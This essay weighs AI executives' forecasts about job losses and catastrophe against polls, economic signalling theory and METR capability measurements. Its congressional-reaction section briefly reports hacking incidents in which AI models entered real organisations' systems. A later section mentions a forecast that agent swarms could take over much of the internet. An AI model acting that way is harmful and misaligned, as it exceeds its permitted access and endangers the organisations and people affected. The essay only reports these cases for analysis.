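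Executives expect AI to have only a modest effect on employment in the next few years. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of senior managers. It found that 78% of American firms were using AI, and most managers said it had so far made little difference to employment. On average they expected it to reduce headcount by 1.2% over three years, which would be about 2 million jobs across the whole economy. That is much more than Goldman's estimate implies, but only a fifth of the losses Amodei's forecast would require. Managers may underestimate a technology that is improving this quickly.

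### The retreat of mid-2026

On 5 May 2026, Amodei invoked the Jevons effect at an Anthropic event about AI in finance in Manhattan, where he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that part expands until each person gets ten times as much done. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treated this as a change of narrative.

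The change was smaller than it seemed. In January, Amodei had used the same figures in *The Adolescence of Technology* to describe a stage that workers pass through before machines take over the last 10% too. In May he described this comfortable stage to the bankers but, apart from a warning about AI's speed, left out most of what follows it.

Altman went further three weeks later, telling a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He attributed this to people caring about dealing with other people, and said he had let an AI answer some of his messages, then gone back to answering them himself. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs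 Apocalypse’* (2026) notes that he gave no employment figures, and that the bank hosting him was among the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs.

On 8 June, Suleyman said in a podcast that he had meant AI would help white-collar workers complete their tasks, not replace their roles. Mousicos calls this a clarification, but it is a weaker claim than Suleyman's original forecast, because a task that AI has "fully automated" no longer needs a person to complete it. The original forecast could prove false in 2027, while AI was already helping white-collar workers with their tasks when he recorded the podcast.

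### New evidence or bad business

David Autor, an MIT economist who studies technology and work, gave the Wall Street Journal two possible explanations for the change of tone, according to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The executives might have noticed that the labour market was not changing as fast as they had expected, or they might have realized that telling people their new product will destroy the economy is terrible for business.

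Some of the evidence usually cited for the optimistic view came too late to have changed anyone's mind in May. Kharazian and colleagues published their study on 30 June, and McCrory wrote his post in July. In May, the executives could have known that unemployment had fallen from 4.6% the previous November, and that in March Anthropic's economists had found almost no effect. But Goldman's April estimate would have given them reason to be less optimistic.

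This was enough to change the view of Altman, who had been expecting large job losses since ChatGPT came out in 2022 and had waited more than three years for them. It cannot explain Suleyman's retreat, because he had made his claim only four months earlier and the period it covered had at least eight months left. Nor does it explain Amodei's. He had already accepted in January that AI was probably not yet displacing workers, so a few more months without displacement should not have surprised him. At the event in May he cited economists' arguments, not new data.

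People who buy AI had changed their minds too. In a January 2025 survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, about 46% of chief executives expected investment in AI to lead to large job cuts. By May 2026, 20% did. Most of them were not preparing to sell shares in an AI company, so their change of mind is better evidence of disappointing, or reassuring, experience with AI than anything Altman said.

The business explanation fits some of the dates well. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a share sale. Suleyman's company charges for Copilot per user, so he had a reason to drop a forecast that made the product sound like a threat to its users. Bob Hutchins, a consultant quoted by 华尔街见闻, argues that nobody can win over bankers and small investors with talk of mass unemployment.

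But ION Analytics had earlier called such talk perfect theatre before a share sale. If the warnings and their withdrawal would both help to sell shares, an approaching sale cannot explain why executives chose one over the other.

Amodei's behaviour is the hardest to explain as a plan to reassure investors. On 11 June, five weeks after he appeared with Dimon, he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which warned of "significant enduring job loss" and discussed a universal basic income. No bad employment figures had come out in between, but his audience had changed from banks that might buy Claude to legislators. He seems to have held much the same views throughout and chosen which half to emphasize. That is a milder fault than changing a forecast to help sell shares, but people who heard only one of the two statements got a misleading impression of his views.

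### The disagreement inside Anthropic

Amodei withdrew almost nothing. In the June essay he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss, and added in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons effect. Suleyman withdrew his wording. Altman withdrew his timing, but said that he had raised a real risk and that "it still may" happen.

Lichtenberg describes McCrory's July post as a rebuttal of Amodei and concludes that the data undermine the scale and timing of the original forecast. That goes too far, because data that end in June 2026 can show only that the forecast did not come true at the earliest possible date, not what will happen by 2030. By one official measure, only about a fifth of American firms were using AI at all in the first half of 2026, so the lack of job losses is weak evidence of what happens once most firms use it heavily.

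McCrory's own forecast is harder to reconcile with Amodei's. If McCrory is right that AI will not noticeably raise unemployment before July 2027, the number of unemployed would have to rise by Amodei's 10 million in the remaining 34 months, or about 300,000 a month. McCrory does think AI that automates innovation could transform the economy, but he does not expect that soon.

In September, McCrory and four colleagues published a model of the American economy in 2030, which they explain in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. In their middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, yet unemployment stays within its historical range. Unemployment exceeds the level of a typical recession only in the extreme scenario, where AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, does nearly all of it alone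 and creates essentially no new tasks for them, and firms adopt it quickly. In that scenario, pay for knowledge workers falls by more than 10%.

The economists give no probabilities for the scenarios. Some outside reviewers called the extreme one more of a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one already understated what the data show. But the conditions for the extreme scenario are close to what Amodei expects AI to be able to do within a year or two. He and his economists therefore seem to disagree less about how labour markets work than about how soon such AI will arrive and how quickly firms will use it. Anthropic also asked 10,980 Americans what they expected of AI and fed their answers into the model. With typical answers, the model projected unemployment of around 5% in 2030. About one person in ten gave answers that produced the extreme scenario.

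## How the public and politicians have reacted

Most Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than Anthropic's economists. In June 2026, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer and 5% expected more. In 2024, the year before Amodei's forecast, 64% already expected fewer.

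Other polls have found similar results with different questions. Semafor reported that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly eight in ten adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In an April Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, said in BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* that people worry more about the labour market than about their own jobs. These views can be consistent, since nine workers in ten would be right to expect to keep their jobs if AI eliminated one job in ten.

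Pew also regularly asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. In June 2026 it was still 52%, after three more years of warnings about jobs and extinction. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% to 55% over those three years. They have the most to lose if Amodei is right about entry-level jobs, but they may be reacting to their own search for work rather than to what he said.

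People in many other countries are less worried about AI than Americans. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares the United States with 24 other countries. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed and 16% of South Koreans. Americans probably hear more from Amodei and Altman than other people do, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because Italians were about as worried as Americans.

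### How many people fear extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity range from about a quarter to almost three-quarters, largely because pollsters ask different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) has the lowest figure, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest. The earliest poll in the table is from YouGov (2023). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the Yahoo poll, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the Politico poll.

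| Poll | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Think AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Think humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
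| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned, but would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely. So the 73% and the 27% can both be accurate. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, because both polls asked about likelihood. People may take "destroy humanity" to mean something less final than extinction, and The Argument polled only registered voters. Headlines tend to omit these differences. Futurism reported the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), although that majority includes people who saw only a moderate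 risk.

Many people held these fears long before Coxon resigned in September 2026. In May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Liberals and conservatives have since diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are worried rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. If the content of the warnings alone had persuaded people, worry should have risen in both groups. Liberals may be reacting partly to who runs the companies and which politicians support them.

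The September warnings do not seem to have changed broad opinions of AI much either. At the end of that month, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pew and AP-NORC questions differ slightly, but a large shift would probably have been visible.

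Before September, few voters treated extinction as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but left it out of their top two, while only about 2% expected extinction and included AI. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore prioritized AI, hardly more than voters in general. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the same poll opposed bans on automation in most industries, but did not oppose them in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already highest.

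### Distrust of the companies

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. 3% said a lot and 21% said some, while 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all. Many Americans who distrust these leaders still do not think the warnings are a trick. In the same survey, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, so at least 47% must have held both views.

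People can consistently distrust AI executives and believe that AI is dangerous, because distrusting those who build it gives them more reason to fear it. Many people may also have heard the warnings from someone other than an executive, such as Hinton or a researcher who resigned. Distrust would weaken the warnings only for people who think the executives are lying about the danger in particular, and the usual survey questions about trust don't measure that.

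Most people also seem to see no contradiction between the companies' promises and their threat to jobs. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78% said replacing human workers, 78% said giving themselves more power, 71% said making scientific and medical advances, and 68% said making tasks easier (CBS News, 2026). At least 49% must therefore have believed that the companies want both to replace workers and to advance science. The companies tell investors something similar, although the respondents who said replacing workers presumably meant it as a criticism.

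Trust in the companies was low before the current dispute and has not fallen very far. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults told Pew Research Center they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 interviews in February, shows that over those two years this share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

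Distrust has not stopped many people from using the products. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. Critics of the marketing theory would expect this, because people can buy a useful tool without being impressed by claims that it could kill them. The polls cannot show whether anyone tried a chatbot because they had heard it was dangerous.

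### Experiments on what the warnings do

Polls do not show why people hold their beliefs, so researchers have also run experiments on the effect of warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence that the warnings do not distract readers, but the experiments did not test whether editors and legislators, who have limited time, neglect one subject for the other.

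In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. But they also questioned 97 Americans before and after giving them a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. The readers came to see AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Serazio suggests that stories about dangerous AI advertise its power to do office work. If so, the articles might have made these readers expect AI to replace more workers, but their views on whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. Doctors and teachers are not typical office workers, though.

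The readers also held developers about as responsible for AI's mistakes as before, which is slight evidence against the idea that frightening stories about machines make people blame companies less. The result on safety testing is less convincing than the one on society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may have invited more doubt. They asked the question about society in the same form both times. They measured both effects immediately after the reading, and these may have lasted less than a day.

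Warnings about jobs seem to change expectations more easily than policy preferences. In three experiments described in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. The study is older than ChatGPT, and workers who have since watched AI do part of their job might react differently. Still, it gives Amodei reason not to assume that a public warning will lead people to demand the help he thinks they need.

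None of these experiments varied who gave the warning. A useful one would show all readers the same paragraph about extinction, attributed to a chief executive for some and a professor for others. Some readers in the executive group could also learn that the company was about to sell shares. Researchers could then ask separately whether readers believed the warning, wanted stricter rules and would consider buying the product. Critics of the companies expect such warnings to make people more interested in buying, but opinion polls can't settle whether they do.

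### Congress and the White House

The September warnings had a much clearer effect on politicians than on the public. Until then, most of the backlash had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch". Courtney Rozen of Reuters wrote that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and included lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI.

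Some politicians were repeating what they already thought. Bernie Sanders, for example, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centres before Coxon's resignation, which strengthened his argument but did not change his position. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, is one of the loudest advocates in Washington of beating China at AI, yet he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that he was already working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. People familiar with the bill told Semafor that it was the only one with a chance before 2027.

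Congress was responding that week to a warning about catastrophe, but the summer's hacking incidents had already made members more receptive. A month before Coxon resigned, Representative Greg Casar and colleagues wrote to Anthropic about three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. They called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Their complaint was about something that had already happened, so it did not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction.

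Common Dreams quoted critics who thought lawmakers were still doing far too little after the warnings. Its article *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with slightly less than half for competing with China. The public therefore gives loss of control and harm to workers roughly equal priority, while the politicians who spoke up in September talked mostly about one of them. Few people thought either party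 was better at handling AI, so a candidate who took up both issues might benefit.

Most people favor restrictions short of a permanent ban. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. These answers are closer to Amodei's plan for pacing than to the demands of Soares or Sanders, even though most respondents do not trust executives like Amodei.

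### Opposition to data centres

By October 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections, according to Ortutay and Sanders. A month earlier, Axios wrote that the backlash against data centres showed how fast public opinion had turned against the AI companies.

Opposition to AI data centres was already strong in the spring, before the September warnings. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Local costs therefore explain the opposition better than any warning about catastrophe. But a dispute over a data centre may be people's only chance to influence AI, so those who fear for their jobs or for humanity may oppose it for those reasons.

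Frontier AI companies could survive a year without Congress's goodwill, but they cannot train models without electricity and buildings. So homeowners angry about their power bills may slow AI more than senators who fear human extinction. That would give companies a practical reason to worry about such complaints, which their leaders' warnings never mention.

### How the companies have responded

In April 2026, the companies still seemed largely unmoved by their unpopularity. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) noted that growing scepticism was not changing what chief executives said, and that Amodei had just repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". That month, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said AI companies needed to do a "much better job" of talking about the technology (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, 2026).

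By the summer, the tone on jobs had changed from "meet your replacement" to "meet your new coworker", as Gizmodo described it. There is little sign that this reassured the public, if that was the aim. In Pew's survey in late June, several weeks after Amodei and Altman had softened their forecasts, more people expected job losses than two years before. Few of them had probably followed what either man said at a conference.

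The companies softened their warnings of catastrophe less than their warnings about jobs. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (The Star, June 2026) contrasts OpenAI's comparison of AI to cars, which became safer with seatbelts and speed limits, with Anthropic's open warning of "loss of control". Anthropic's Jack Clark wanted the industry to be able to slow down. This difference makes commercial sense. Employees may resist a product whose maker says it will replace them, whereas most of the public already wants safety rules, so a company that asks for them is at least agreeing with its customers.

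But the companies do not appear to have wanted the September reaction. Axios reported that they were in "full panic" and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. They also struggled to find a better message. Someone who mostly uses a chatbot to write emails may doubt that AI will transform their life. If the company replies that later models will be vastly more powerful, it invites the question of why it is racing to build them.

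Anthropic has also invited the public to send it hard questions. That is sensible for a distrusted company, but people also need a way to check the answers. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the hacking incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) told the company that this was something "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while it withheld the logs. Amodei later promised outside evaluators continuing access, which would go further towards meeting that complaint, provided that they can publish what they find.

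## How much weight industry forecasts deserve

Nobody can check a claim about 2030 the way an outside evaluator with a company's logs can check what a model did last summer. People who hear such a claim from Amodei or Altman therefore have to judge it partly by what the speaker stands to gain or lose. Economists worked out the logic of these judgments long before AI was a commercial product.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

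Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that listeners cannot check when they hear it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that it can still convey some but not all of what the speaker knows. Suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public thinks every value is equally likely. The company always wants the public to believe a number 10 points higher than the truth. The public cannot take an exact figure at face value, because a company that knew the answer was 40 would say 50.

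People can still believe a vaguer forecast from a company that wants them to overestimate. Suppose the true value is between 0 and 100, the company wants people to believe a number 10 points too high, and it says only "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above it. People will then assume 15 after "low" and 65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true value is exactly 30, the company wants them to believe 40, which is 25 points from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 30 it does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high", so it reports the correct range. If it wanted to add 25 points or more, people could learn nothing from what it said.

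Amodei's 25% may therefore show that he thinks the danger is serious without showing that 25% is a better estimate than 15% or 40%.

A costly signal is one that is easier for a sincere speaker to send than for an insincere one. Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. Suppose a degree raises a graduate's pay by $50,000 over a career, and studying costs a capable applicant $30,000 in fees and effort but a less capable one $70,000. Only the capable will study, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if students learn nothing useful. If studying cost everyone $30,000, everyone would enrol and the degree would be worthless as a signal. Even a large sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be less willing to make it.

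### What a warning is worth

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Someone gives a claim about danger a 10% chance of being true. They think companies would issue a cheap warning 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. For a warning that costs the speaker something, they put the two rates at 60% and 10%. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false:

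| | Warnings about true claims | Warnings about false claims | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap warning | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Costly warning | 60 | 90 | 40% |

The warning that requires little sacrifice from the company moves this person from 10% to 14%, and the one that requires a large sacrifice moves them to 40%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, and that ratio is 1.5 for the first warning and 6 for the second. Someone who started at 1% would end up at 1.5% after the first warning or about 6% after the second.

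Several easily made warnings can add up to stronger evidence, but only if the speakers reached their views separately. Three independent warnings would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 27%. If two of the speakers were repeating the first, it would rise only to 14%. The people who run frontier AI companies have worked together, hire one another's staff and read the same essays, so the right estimate is probably closer to 14%.

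The 60% rate for easily made warnings about false claims may be too high for most companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. If companies found it useful to talk about rogue AI whether or not the danger was real, more of them would presumably do it. But the study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, and companies founded out of fear of AI may well warn more readily.

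People risked little by signing the one-sentence extinction statement, and they risk little by stating a p(doom), their estimated probability of AI catastrophe, so neither is strong evidence. Getting a risk factor wrong in a prospectus is riskier because investors can sue, but lawyers list almost every danger, so a warning is likely to appear whether or not the danger is serious. Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon hurt the company, but it is almost no evidence about extinction because the dispute was about other dangers.

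The real cases closest to the second row are Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks, despite the publicity it gained, and resignations such as Coxon's. Even these show only what people believe. A sincere researcher who is mistaken will resign as readily as one who is right, so even some warnings backed by great sacrifice will be false.

### Separating four kinds of forecast

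AI executives often predict in a single interview what the technology will be able to do, who will use it, what will happen to jobs and whether humanity will survive. They know much more about some of these subjects than others, so their forecasts deserve different amounts of trust.

| Subject | Example | What companies know that outsiders don't | When events can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI will write 90% of code | How unreleased models perform | Within months |
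| Adoption | Banks will hand analysts' work to agents | What their own customers do | Within a few years |
| Social effects | Unemployment will reach 10–20% | Very little | After several years, with disputes about the cause |
| Catastrophe | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Some test results and incidents | Perhaps never |

### The record on capability

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. By that autumn he was saying that many of Anthropic's own teams had reached 90%. But in October Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code. A year later AI was writing most of Google's production code, according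 to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Amodei was therefore right about the direction of programming and roughly right about his own company, but too early for the industry.

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in March 2025, so on that trend it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so forecasts that extended the old trend were much too low.

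Statisticians have questioned the exact lengths of METR's time horizons more than how fast they are growing. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Models therefore progressed through that range easily, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

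The larger doubt concerns which tasks METR can time and score. A computer can check whether a program works, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

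OpenAI has published figures from its own research staff. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal. Two months later, OpenAI released more detailed data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

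The two announcements are compatible, since an intern may ask for help, but they leave very different impressions. OpenAI also chose and defined the goal, measured whether it had been met, and announced the result.

If agents complete about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on that work is around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's best figure. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that forecasts others have extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models and 41 times Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because real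 work is messier than a test.

Independent forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after one new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of up to 27 hours suggests that the January forecast was quite good, although METR had changed the tasks.

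The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, something they had expected to take 12 months took 16.

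| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code within six months | About right at Anthropic; nearly half at Google | Too early outside Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: essentially all code within a year | "Most" at Google 19 months later | Too early |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
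| METR's 2025 trend: about 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Much too slow |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | About 75% of the predicted speed | Somewhat too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours | About right so far |

This is a respectable record for the industry. When a company says that AI will soon do a task whose results a computer can check, it will probably be right, though perhaps some months late. Much less evidence supports its forecasts about work that depends on judgment. Amodei's larger prediction, that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might arrive by about January 2028, covers both kinds of work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for that prediction in mathematics, but not in management or biology.

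### Why the record does not carry over to jobs

Altman says he was right about the technology but wrong about the economy. That is unsurprising, because seeing new models early reveals very little about the labour market.

AI capability and adoption also grow at different speeds, so someone who predicted capability perfectly could still be badly wrong about adoption. Saeri and colleagues cite census figures showing that the share of large American companies using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, an increase of about a quarter. At METR's latest rate of doubling, the length of the tasks AI can handle would have almost quadrupled over the same seven months.

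METR does not claim that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share METR's chart as proof of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a contractor in the first week, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such score.

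Forecasters sometimes blur this distinction too. In November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Although this sounds like Suleyman's forecast, it is about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true while most insurers still employed people to handle claims.

Koçak and colleagues found evidence that people who argue about AI's effect on jobs often disagree about something other than AI's abilities. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from podcast interviews and checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about extinction, but in only 37% of the pairs about jobs. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether displaced workers will recover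 without government help and whether the gains will go to a few people. Altman's access to unreleased models doesn't help him answer either question.

### Why nobody can score a prediction of extinction in time

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one and survival would not clearly prove the pessimists wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives zero, and a listener thinks each equally likely to have the better estimate. After ten years of survival, the listener should still give the pessimist a 47% chance of having the better estimate. If the pessimist had forecast 25%, the figure would be 43%. A decade of evidence would therefore hardly settle the argument, and a company would have to decide what to build long before then.

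Some forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked. Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents "could" take over much of the internet by September 2027. If none has by then, people should trust his sense of timing less, although he only said it was possible. Executives who warn of catastrophe would be much easier to judge if they named other events they expect to come first and said how much each would change their estimate.

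Expert surveys combine many opinions, but they do not solve the problem. Saeri and colleagues describe a panel of 272 AI risk specialists who rated 24 dangers and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual. This supports Amodei less than it seems to, because the panel's definition of a catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which fall far short of the end of civilization.

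### Forecasters with less to sell

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is more dramatic than anything Amodei has said about timing. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

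The group sells no AI and runs on donations and grants, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *AI Futures Project*. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his dramatic break with it in 2024. Vox reported that year that he had refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them, but his willingness to lose them is good evidence that he means what he says. However, he also has a reputation to protect, and it depends on AI advancing quickly.

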